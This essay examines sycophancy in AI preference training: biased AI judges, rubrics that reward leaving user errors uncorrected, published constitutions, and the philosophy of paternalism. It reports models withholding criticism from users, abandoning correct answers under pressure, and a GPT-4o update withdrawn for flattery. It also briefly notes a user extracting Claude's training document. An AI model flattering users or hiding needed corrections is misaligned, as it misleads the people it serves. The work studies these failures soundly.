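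When addressing the user, the models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4% for Llama and none for Claude. Telling the models about the user's mood made them withhold criticism more often, by an average of 12.9 percentage points for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed one and 7.8 for a joyful one. In a companion test on 400 posts with unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed as evaluators rarely switched to full agreement. They more often found some merit in the opinion or avoided taking a position, especially when the user was unhappy.

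Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The evaluating model was asked to comment on someone's actions, while the conversing model received only the post, and a friend who hears such a story doesn't always judge it either. A softened verdict also isn't necessarily less accurate. The models' outside verdicts varied widely, with Qwen 2.5 finding the narrator in the wrong in 58% of cases and Claude in 94%. These rates can't all be right, so a developer who chooses a judge also chooses its severity.

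During preference training, an AI judge reads about the juror as an evaluator and compares two possible replies. If it judges her as critically as it judged "the narrator", it will reward the reply that says she breached her duty, and the assistant will learn to tell the user so directly. This is a good argument for AI feedback, but neither study trained a model to test it. The judge also reads everything the user wrote, including that she is lonely, and choosing the best reply to a lonely person is a different task from deciding whether she acted wrongly. The same judge could choose one reply under a principle that favors accuracy and the other under a principle that favors support.

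### The judge's own tastes

A judge with no stake in the conversation may still be influenced by things unrelated to truth, such as the order of the answers. Lee and colleagues found that the judge's choice depended on which answer came first, particularly with smaller models. They asked every question twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If a judge gives the correction about antibiotics a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.7. This works because a developer can reverse the order without changing the answers, whereas swapping their length or warmth would require rewriting them.

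Kim and Khashabi cite earlier studies in which models preferred longer answers of similar quality. In their own conversational tests, models gave up a right answer 16% of the time when the rebuttal contained only a wrong answer, 34% when it also included about half of the reasoning for that answer, and 45% when it included all of it. Quality also mattered, since an independent grading model scored successful rebuttals higher, relative to the original arguments, than failed ones.

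Human raters, even experts, tend to favor longer answers too. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to 100 patients' questions, written by other physicians or by one of two language models. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and they scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when the raters judged each answer as a whole, but 0.99 when they judged single sentences. The researchers suspect that raters had mistaken brevity for a lack of substance. A developer could also ask an AI judge to rate each sentence separately, although this makes it harder to notice what an answer leaves out.

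Confident wording may also sway an AI judge. The bare assertion "The answer should be C" persuaded models 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a full argument in neutral language. That assertion came from a user, and confidence might sway a judge less when it appears in one of two answers being compared. If it does sway the judge, the assistant will learn to sound certain, as Wen and colleagues' model did with human evaluators.

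Judges may also favor answers like their own. When Kim and Khashabi's models compared their own wrong answers with correct ones, they kept the wrong answer 44% of the time. The models may have preferred a familiar style, but a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer will also probably find the same reasoning plausible again. Either way, when Claude grades Claude in training, the judge is likely to be weakest where the assistant makes mistakes.

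Finally, a judge may carry over values from earlier human ratings. When Bai and colleagues had their judge reason in writing, they used a model trained on crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness, because it reasoned better than a model without such training. Their other judge and the one Lee and colleagues used had not been through reinforcement learning. Today's assistants have, so when one serves as judge, past raters' preferences may influence its verdicts even if no person rates the new answers. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify such biases, and recommend that carefully trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

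### Agreement with experts

How often AI judges agree with experts depends on the field and on the question. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same medical answers as their physicians. The model agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other, and sometimes better. Agreement was low on whether an answer told the patient about risks, but the physicians didn't agree much among themselves either (κ = 0.24 when they rated whole answers, against 0.74 for correctness). To notice a missing warning, a rater has to decide what the answer should have contained. This low agreement is a serious problem for detecting sycophancy, because a flattering answer can mislead by leaving out a caveat without stating anything false.

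The good result on correctness also needs some care. The physicians rated nearly all the models' answers as correct, and the researchers used a version of kappa (Randolph's) that treats every point on the scale as equally likely by chance. Suppose a physician marks 95% of answers as correct on a three-point scale and an AI judge marks every answer as correct without reading it. They agree 95% of the time, which gives

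κ = (0.95 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.93

Nothing suggests that GPT-4o behaved like this. But when most answers are correct, high agreement is weak evidence of how well a judge would spot the few wrong ones, which are the ones that matter in preference training.

Bologna and colleagues cite one study in which experts agreed with a GPT model on the correctness of medical answers 75% of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. This pattern is consistent with AI judges doing best where experts can appeal to settled facts. When experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, a judge can't match all of them.

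### Why more copies don't help

An AI judge is cheap enough to ask many times, which suggests taking an average. Whether this helps depends on what kind of error the judge makes. Suppose each copy of a judge scores the correction about antibiotics relative to the warm, mistaken answer as

score = d + b + e

where d is the correction's real advantage, b is a leaning that all copies share and e is random variation that differs from one reading to the next. The judge picks the correction if the score is above zero. Let d be 1, and let e follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 25 copies shrinks the standard deviation of e to 0.4 but leaves b as it was.

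| Shared leaning b | One copy picks the correction | Average of 25 copies picks the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 69% | 99% |
| Towards warmth (b = −1.5) | 40% | 11% |

As with majority votes among labelers, averaging improves a judge that is usually right and worsens one that is usually wrong. The numbers are invented, but averaging does harm whenever the shared bias outweighs the real advantage, and the agreement among the 25 copies will then look like confirmation. Human labelers share errors too, as the misconception experiment showed, but they have at least learned from different sources, while copies of a model have the same training.

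Experiments with averaging a judge's answers have had mixed results. Bai and colleagues had a judge reason through each comparison five times and found that averaging the probabilities made it slightly more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons that they had written and ranked. Lee and colleagues found that a similar method lowered the judge's agreement with human raters. Neither experiment isolates a shared error, and agreement with raters isn't the same as accuracy, but the results show that asking the judge again is not a reliable remedy. Bai and colleagues also made their reward model more robust by varying the principle from one comparison to the next, but this only changed the question put to the same judge.

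A panel of different models should do better than copies of one model if their errors differ. The seven models that Li and colleagues tested differed by up to 36 percentage points in how often they found the narrator in the wrong, but all became more lenient when the narrator was the user. If they also all favour gentle answers when they act as judges, which the study didn't test, combining their votes won't remove that bias.

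## Does the bias move to whoever writes the principles?

If a panel of AI judges favours gentle answers, a developer may hope to correct this by writing better principles. The result then depends on both what the principles say and how the judge interprets them. Researchers can test these influences separately by changing only the principles, so that any difference in the trained model comes from whoever wrote them, and then changing only the judge, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from interpretation.

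### The same judge with different principles

In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the principles but used the same language model as the judge throughout. They chose 20 values that a developer might well want in an assistant, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, and used two rubrics for each, one that put the value first and one that put its opposite first. They trained 41 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps each, with one copy for each rubric and one for a neutral version of the judge.

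They then sent each copy about 3,300 messages in which a user makes a claim, and counted how often the copy failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. They call this inappropriate agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

All 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement when emphasized than when suppressed. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it might have kept growing. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. Each gap has a sampling error of roughly two points either way, and the largest of the 20 is probably inflated by luck, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 20 gaps are in the same direction.

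The principles therefore made a modest difference. The copy trained with a neutral judge still let about 38% of the claims pass, so most of the problem came from elsewhere, perhaps from the model's earlier training or a small model's limited knowledge. Most of the suppressed rubrics explicitly told the judge to favor accuracy or correction, yet on average they lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. The empathy rubric that put factual accuracy first left the model slightly above the neutral level.

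### How "social harmony" came to mean leaving errors alone

The researchers took the values from a catalog of values that appear in real conversations with AI assistants. They gave each one to Claude Opus and asked for criteria for grading answers on that value. They did not mention sycophancy or agreement in the request.

For "social harmony", the model had to describe good and bad answers in terms of harmony alone. Correcting someone risks a disagreement, so a correction counted against an answer. In the finished rubric, the best answers "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and answers that "prioritize being right over being harmonious" are penalized. Harmony ranked above truth because one value had been turned into a complete standard for grading, not because anyone had decided that it matters more.

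Other rubrics have a similar bias. The one for customer focus penalizes answers that put "abstract accuracy" above the user's experience, and the one for supportiveness penalizes answers that challenge the user's position. Under any of these rubrics, the warm, mistaken answer about leftover antibiotics would probably score higher than the correction.

A slight tilt in a rubric can have a large effect, because the training algorithm looks only at how answers to the same request compare. The model writes eight answers, the judge scores each from 1 to 5, and the software converts the score to a reward r between 0 and 1. It then computes

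advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four of the eight answers go along with the user's mistake and four correct it. If the judge gives the agreeable ones 5 and the corrections 1, the rewards are 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the judge prefers agreement only slightly and gives 4 and 3, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.5, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.125, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Real answers also differ in length, clarity and much else, which dilutes the effect.

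A constitution normally contains many principles, and one about honesty would offset one about harmony. In the procedure of Bai and colleagues, this happens only on average across comparisons, because the judge sees a single randomly chosen principle for each one. How much honesty counts then depends on how many of the principles concern it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to produce this effect. They had a language model rate how likely each of 3,602 values was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For each of the top 200, they then asked which answer a judge devoted to that value would choose in 20 scenarios, and they drew their final 20 values from those that most often led to the sycophantic answer. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant principles can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often they do.

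When the researchers repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing "self-expression" or "context-awareness" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing "clinical precision", "realistic expectations" or "intellectual objectivity" reduced it. The random draw also produced a rubric for environmental consciousness under which the best answers affirm the user's environmentalist framing "even when scientific evidence is mixed or contested". That rubric would favor users with environmentalist views over users with other views.

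### The same principles with different judges

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, held the principles fixed and varied the model applying them. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether answers from real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For two of them, on recognizing a right to equality and on wanting only what benefits humanity, the models disagreed in more than 85% of cases.

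Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departs from the usual reading 13% of the time, all five agree in only

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

of cases. The researchers also reworded the rules. The original constitution asks which of two answers better supports equality, for example, whereas the adapted rule says that an answer must support it. An answer about pancakes neither supports nor opposes equality, and judges may differ on whether that counts as compliance. They would perhaps agree more often when choosing between two answers, as they do in preference training.

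Some of the disagreement has a pattern, however. Borrowing from legal theory, He and colleagues prompted the same models to read each rule either narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, all five models tended by default towards the broad one, though to different degrees. For a few rules, most of the models tended towards the narrow one instead.

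Breadth matters for sycophancy because a rule against harm can cover only physical harm or hurt feelings too. On the narrow reading, a judge should clearly prefer the answer that stops the woman with the cold from taking the wrong tablets. On the broad reading, it also has to consider whether the correction will embarrass her. A developer can reduce such differences by telling the judge how to read a rule. The researchers tried 12 reading strategies on the five most disputed rules, and the judges usually disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. But whoever picks the strategy also influences the verdicts, and the experiment didn't test whether the verdicts were right, only whether the judges agreed.

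### When principles conflict or run out

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles settles a comparison. They used 21 principles from a public consultation and two datasets of human judgments about safety, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and a Chinese dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which answer, if either, each principle favored.

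A pair of answers is in consensus if at least one principle favors one answer and none favors the other. It is in conflict if two principles favor different answers, and in indifference if no principle favors either. Conflict occurred in 15 to 20% of pairs, and the rest were split between consensus and indifference. In cases of indifference, the rater's choice has no basis in the list of principles. The researchers call the freedom that the principles leave to the rater "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges.

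Raters didn't always follow the principles, even when the principles agreed with each other. The table's consensus columns show how often each rater chose the answer that the principles rejected. The priority columns show the share of principle pairs that the rater ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators.

| Rater | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Different priorities, HH-RLHF | Different priorities, PKU |
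|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on their labels (Llama-3) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

GPT-4o's record is near-perfect because GPT-4o itself decided what the principles favored, as Buyl and colleagues point out. This also affects the figure for people. When an annotator goes against a consensus that GPT-4o found, the annotator may have been careless or GPT-4o may have misread a principle, and the 28.9% includes both. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses these results, describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles a developer writes down can differ considerably from those it enforces. This describes the gap fairly, but the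 experiment can't show whether the annotator or GPT-4o misread the principles.

The priorities come from the conflicts. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won against each other one, then gave every principle c a weight w such that

P(c prevails over c′) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w − w′)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of answers. Suppose a constitution asks for accuracy and for reassurance, and the two conflict over the antibiotics. A judge that gives accuracy a weight 1.1 points higher will side with the correction 75% of the time. A judge that gives reassurance the extra 1.1 points will do so 25% of the time. A reward model trained on the verdicts of the first will put the correction about 1.1 points ahead, and one trained on the verdicts of the second will put it 1.1 points behind, though both judges had the same constitution. (The weights are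 invented.)

In the HH-RLHF data, human annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek mostly gave the most weight to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. These results show that a developer who publishes an unranked list of principles leaves much of the decision to the judge. The datasets concern harmful requests and have little to do with flattery, so they don't show which of the models would tell a user she is wrong.

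In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this to a court's position. Precedent mostly decides a case that resembles earlier ones, but in an unfamiliar case the court has to weigh competing interests, and its own values play a greater part. Courts also give reasons that later courts can follow or reject, whereas an AI judge that returns only a probability for each answer gives none.

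Training can also fail to pass on the priorities in the labels. When Buyl and colleagues used their reward models to train two small models, the two models' rankings of the principles came no closer to the human annotators' rankings. This is weak evidence because the small models judged inconsistently even before training, but it suggests that neither the writer of the principles nor the judge fully controls what the assistant learns.

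### Would rewarding only truth be neutral?

A developer might try to avoid these conflicts by rewarding only truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to do roughly this, using four collections of true and false statements that covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They removed the little political content they found, then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in each pair on the same political topic.

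The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four collections. The difference was usually greater in larger models. It was largest on labor unions and reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

On some topics this lean need not be a bias. If a left-leaning statement about the climate is closer to the scientific evidence, a reward model trained on truth should prefer it. That explanation doesn't work for labor unions, where the statements mostly express what people value. The researchers also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style, by training a simple model that uses only short runs of words. Style could explain the result for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections. The researchers don't know where the rest of the lean comes from. The base models may have learned during pretraining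 that certain facts and certain opinions tend to appear together.

The reward models were small even for 2024, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a language model wrote the political statements, so current systems may not lean the same way or as much. Later rankings by Buyl and colleagues show that much larger models also have their own value priorities when judging, though the rankings don't measure political lean. For sycophancy, the older result is mainly a warning about the choice of data, because someone has to decide which truths a model will learn from, and the model may learn more from them than that person intended.

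### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's is the constitution for Claude. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024, expanded to 63 pages in February 2025, and has revised since.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both reject flattery. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution emphasizes honesty partly because it is a core part of human ethics and partly because of Claude's influence on society. The February 2025 Model Spec has a section called "Seek the truth together". It calls for models to take clear positions on matters such as disinformation and for ChatGPT to be a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI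 is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*.

A judge following either document would prefer the correction about antibiotics. The documents differ more on what users are owed. Anthropic's constitution appeals to people's deep interests, so a judge applying it has to decide what those interests are. The Model Spec relies more on giving developers and users control. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override.

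Suppose a writer shares a draft of her novel and asks only for encouragement. A judge applying a document based on control would give her request a lot of weight and could reasonably reward an answer that respects it, while a judge applying one based on interests must also consider whether she is about to send a weak draft to 40 agents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult tradeoffs it offers advice on, but this kind of advice leaves a judge plenty of discretion.

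Anthropic says that the philosopher Amanda Askell is the primary author and wrote most of Claude's constitution, and that Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Many other people contributed, as did several Claude models. The models' contribution complicates the idea that bias moves from the rater to the author, because when Claude grades answers by the constitution, it applies principles that earlier versions of Claude helped to write. If those versions favored gentle answers, that preference could have entered both the principles and the judge. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the models contributed.

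In OpenAI's case, the company is at the top of its own chain of command. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, observes that this edition places all the other rules inside the chain, so whoever acts for the platform can change them.

OpenAI's experience also shows that publishing a principle can achieve little by itself. In February 2025, the company published its line that the assistant should not be a sponge that doles out praise. Two months later, it released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattery. The model learned from its rewards, which no longer matched the published principle.

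### Principles from the public

A developer that doesn't want to impose its own views can ask the public for principles. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. According to He and colleagues, participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. That is about 38 votes each, so a typical participant judged only a small fraction of the proposals. The organizers kept the statements that won enough support across groups with different opinions, and rewrote them as instructions to choose the answer that has more of a given quality.

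He and colleagues criticize the results. Some proposals contradicted each other, such as one that AI should accept people of all races and orientations and another that it should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others looked unserious, including one that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The organizers filtered out many of these, but the rest still contained conflicts and some very vague wording. Deciding whether a proposal is a joke or an unpopular opinion takes judgment, and so does rewriting it. A public process therefore leaves the organizers with considerable influence, though less than if they had written everything themselves.

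In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that draws on two kinds of public input. Annotators wrote reasons for preferring one answer to another, and survey respondents described how AI should behave, apart from any particular conversation. A language model rewrites each contribution as one or more general principles. Software groups similar principles, a language model summarizes the most typical ones in each group, and the highest-scoring summaries become the constitution.

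The reasons are useful because a choice alone can be interpreted in many ways. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely express confusion. The annotator preferred the longer one because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase in English, sounded dismissive. Without that reason, an outsider might conclude that people want more detail.

But a rater's stated reason can also turn personal taste into a rule. In another example, a user asks for an in-depth explanation of a topic but doesn't name it. One answer asks which topic. The other also asks, then lists promises to use simple language, give examples and include a summary. The annotator slightly preferred the second as more structured, and the language model turned this into a principle that answers should provide a clear and detailed plan. If that principle were added to the constitution,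 raters' common preference for longer answers would become a public rule.

For reducing sycophancy, a more important advantage of the survey is that people answer it when they are not being corrected. A woman who is well can say that an assistant should tell her when she is wrong about a medicine. When she later has a cold, that principle would favor a correction she might reject in the moment. Her survey answer is closer to an informed preference than a thumbs-up is. One respondent put the prohibition of misleading content among the most important principles.

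Others asked for things that could work against it. One wrote that AI should be friendly and uplifting, remember past conversations and learn what the user likes. Both wishes are reasonable, but the Meta experiment suggests what may happen when a judge puts too much weight on friendliness. Another part of the same study is relevant to the wish for AI that remembers the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points on average across 14 models. People who state their values in a survey don't have to say which should take priority when two conflict.

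In a further survey comparing the texts of two constitutions, participants strongly preferred the one made by the new method to one inferred from choices alone, and considered it more coherent and morally grounded. When Bell and colleagues trained models on the two constitutions, the models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, though the one trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. They did not test whether that model corrected mistaken users more often.

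### Can readers contest what they can read?

Defenders of written principles can reply that bias in a text is at least visible. Anyone who reads the rubric for social harmony can find the offending sentence, and a developer could delete it in a minute. Nobody can find and remove a bias that way in a million thumbs-ups. Buyl and colleagues had to use a language model to infer the priorities of HH-RLHF's annotators from their choices, and those priorities are still uncertain. Written principles can also be published, and in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that one reason to share such a document is that people who care about details will point out mistakes.

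The reply holds only for principles that a developer chooses to publish, and only once they are published. Anthropic trained Claude on a version of its constitution before the public had seen it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude’s new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a long document about its values, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026.

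Published principles may also leave out the text that introduces the bias. A published list of values that included "social harmony" would have alarmed hardly anyone. The problem was in the grading rubric that a model wrote from those two words, and a developer can publish its principles without publishing its rubrics. The judge's verdicts are a further step removed from the principles, so someone who reads that an assistant should balance honesty with compassion still doesn't know how the judge scored the two answers about antibiotics.

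Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to be open about where its behavior departs from what the company intended. Buyl and colleagues ask more specifically that developers report how often raters go against the principles and which principles take priority when two conflict. Outsiders could then challenge how raters apply the principles as well as the principles themselves. These figures would still depend on a person or a model deciding what each principle favors in each case. GPT-4o did this in the researchers' study.

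## Who may judge on the user's behalf, and how could that judgment be checked?

Published principles can show what a developer wanted its raters to reward, but not that anyone was entitled to choose for the user. Developers seldom explain why a rater's judgment should count. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they may hold authority because they represent the people the system will affect.

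Raters can provide evidence or exercise authority, and the two roles are easy to confuse. A physician who says that antibiotics don't act on cold viruses is providing evidence, which is only as good as her knowledge. When a representative panel votes for blunter corrections, it exercises authority, and the developer has a reason to act on the vote even if the developer would have voted the other way. The raters' role affects how a developer should hire them, what it should ask them and how it should interpret their disagreements.

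| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | A labeler's mistake, which designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is wrong, and a majority is often right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Part of the finding, so the proportions should be kept |
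| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to say this? | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

If labelers are extending the designers' judgment, they should pick whichever answer about antibiotics the company would prefer, even the warm, mistaken one if the company values support above accuracy. If the company wants evidence of which answer is correct, it should hire someone who knows the medicine, because even a thousand votes from people who don't are worth little. A representative panel could reasonably decide whether an assistant should volunteer corrections that nobody requested, but it can't determine by vote whether the tablets work.

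Vague instructions leave raters unsure which role they have. In Coyne's example, OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. How to interpret the three psychiatrists' disagreement over answers about mental health also depends on their role. If they were giving evidence about facts, their low agreement suggests that some of them are wrong. If they were exercising authority, some disagreement is expected, but three psychiatrists trained in one country don't represent the users.

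Some roles also conflict. A developer can't claim that a panel has independent authority while removing members who disagree with the staff. It can use a panel as both an extension of its designers and a source of evidence if those designers want the truth, but then it should choose raters for their knowledge and accept verdicts it dislikes.

Coyne is most concerned about misattribution, where a company misdescribes what its raters did. Suppose a company hires psychiatrists to check whether answers follow its rule of disclosing that they come from an AI, then announces that psychiatrists approve of 95% of its answers. The figure mostly reflects the company's rule, but users will take it as a clinical judgment and may trust the assistant too much. If an answer then harms someone, the experts will seem to share the blame for a choice they never made, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

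OpenAI's work with clinicians shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell who set the standard. OpenAI disclosed that it wrote the behavior guides itself, but someone who hears only that more than 170 clinicians took part could easily overestimate their influence on it. It would help to know how often the clinicians and the company disagreed, and whose view prevailed.

### The user as she would be if informed

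None of these roles quite amounts to acting for the woman with the cold. A physician who picks the correction might say she is choosing what the patient would choose with the relevant medical knowledge. In Coyne's terms this is a claim to give evidence, but about an unusual fact, namely what someone the physician has never met would want.

Philosophers call theories built on such wishes full-information accounts of a person's good. In Peter Railton's influential version, set out in *Moral Realism* (1986), what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler with an upset stomach who craves milk because he doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. It matters that the informed self advises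 the actual one rather than choosing for itself, because a fully informed Lonnie would not need advice about dehydration.

The antibiotics case fits this account well, since the user is wrong about one fact and the correction serves her own aim.

David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that there may be no single informed viewpoint from which to compare the lives a person could lead. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. For example, an informed version of the writer who wants only encouragement for her novel would have to compare writing happily for years, unaware that the book is weak, with writing after being told so. She can't know what the first life is like from the inside while knowing that the book is weak. A literary agent who rates the answers can judge whether the draft will sell,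 but can't infer from that which life the writer would prefer.

A patient with a physician's knowledge still wouldn't have the physician's temperament, working habits or fear of blame. An expert's rating can substitute for the rating an informed user would give only where those differences don't affect the choice.

### Correcting people who haven't asked

Some philosophers think experts may sometimes act without guessing what the user would want. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) notes in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people are biased and overestimate their own reasoning. We can see why others should take advice, but tend to see no need to take it ourselves. Because people therefore can't be relied on to seek correction, he argues, others are sometimes justified in interfering with their inquiry without consulting them, for their own epistemic good. The experiments on sycophancy lend this some support,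 since most of the students whose chatbot confirmed their misconceptions didn't notice.

Answer B, the correction, hardly interferes with the user, who can still ask someone else or take the tablets anyway. Joshi says in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that choosing what to emphasize in a summary isn't interference, but withholding relevant evidence can be. The standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury so that it will reach a more accurate verdict. Raters therefore need to justify paternalism mainly when they reward an answer for what it conceals or distorts.

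In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why it is good for someone to be better informed. If the reason is that knowledge improves her wellbeing, then a useful falsehood may sometimes be justified too. Bullock mentions placebos and official exaggerations of the dangers of drugs. Similarly, telling people with colds that leftover antibiotics could easily kill them might deter more of them than an accurate correction would, and a rubric that scored deterrence would reward the exaggeration. If truth is instead valuable for its own sake, it is doubtful that its value outweighs a person's right to decide. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in physics. She learns something true, but she could fairly complain.

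The interest in truth avoids part of this dilemma because it is based on the user's own informed wishes. Most people presumably wouldn't want a medical assistant to frighten them with falsehoods, even for their own good. But some patients don't want to know a test result, and it is hard to argue that an assistant that tells them anyway is acting on their wishes.

Ahlstrom-Vij restricts paternalism to cases where the other reasons, such as justice or health, either favor interfering or are neutral. Bullock replies that this condition would rule out nearly every case, since a competent adult's claim to run her own life is always some reason against interfering. The benefits and harms then have to be weighed case by case, which is difficult for a rater who sees only a few lines of text.

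Joshi raises a separate problem that remains even if we set autonomy aside. A piece of evidence means different things to people who know different things, so withholding it to protect one true belief may prevent another. Suppose raters reward answers that omit that some sore throats are bacterial, because mentioning it might encourage people to take antibiotics for a cold. A user with a sore throat gets such an answer, and her son had strep throat last week. If the answer had mentioned bacteria, she would have thought of her son's illness and gone for a test. Raters who know the medicine perfectly could still cause this harm because they don't know about the son.

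Asking users for consent beforehand is one way to reduce the problem. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in the essay collection *Epistemic Paternalism*, point out that jurors and scientists in blinded experiments willingly accept roles in which others withhold information from them. A user could similarly choose in advance how readily an assistant should correct her. However, many people would probably never change the setting, so the developer would still decide for them by choosing the default.

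### Facts, risks and tone

When an answer depends on a fact, an expert's judgment is strong evidence of whether the answer is correct, while a user's preference is almost no evidence. But the developer still has to identify the experts, and it may know no more about medicine, for example, than its users do. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias or self-interest, and track records. He warns that extra experts add little support if they merely repeat one another. Persuasive arguments are a weak guide because laypeople often can't follow the technical steps. Track records are better because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction that only an expert could have made.

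Questions of risk mix facts and values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cold remedy raises the chance of being well by Friday by 10 percentage points and has a 5% chance of causing a sleepless night. If V is how much Friday matters to the user and C is how much she minds a sleepless night, the remedy is worth taking when

0.10 × V > 0.05 × C

or when V is more than half of C. A pharmacist knows the two probabilities much better than the user does. But the user knows whether she has a job interview on Friday, and nothing in pharmacology tells anyone how much that should count. A rater who marks down every answer that mentions the remedy has put a personal value in place of V.

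Experts may not notice when they do this. Aude Bandini's essay, one of those Bernal and Axtell introduce, examines patients who don't follow medical advice. Doctors usually suspect that these patients don't grasp how serious their illness is or that they lack willpower. Bandini questions that assumption and defends what patients know about their own condition. A rater who made the same assumption would treat a user's considered choice as an error for the assistant to correct.

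Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgment on each quality, from raters suited to it. People with the relevant knowledge would judge whether a dosage is right, and a representative sample of the public would decide whether an assistant should take a stand on a political controversy. Coyne mostly leaves tone to the designers, since it is their product and there is no correct answer. That seems to give designers too much say when users can choose a tone themselves, as ChatGPT's customers can. If the woman with the cold can say whether she wants to be corrected gently, nobody else needs the authority to decide that for her.

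Somebody must decide how much each separate judgment counts when they are combined into one reward. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests also asking whether designers should set the weights, experts should inform them, or the public should decide. When the judgments concern medical accuracy and tone, a developer can reduce the conflict by requiring accuracy and rewarding tone only among accurate answers. This doesn't work for risk, where the dispute is often about which accurate statement to put first.

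### Preferences made up on the spot

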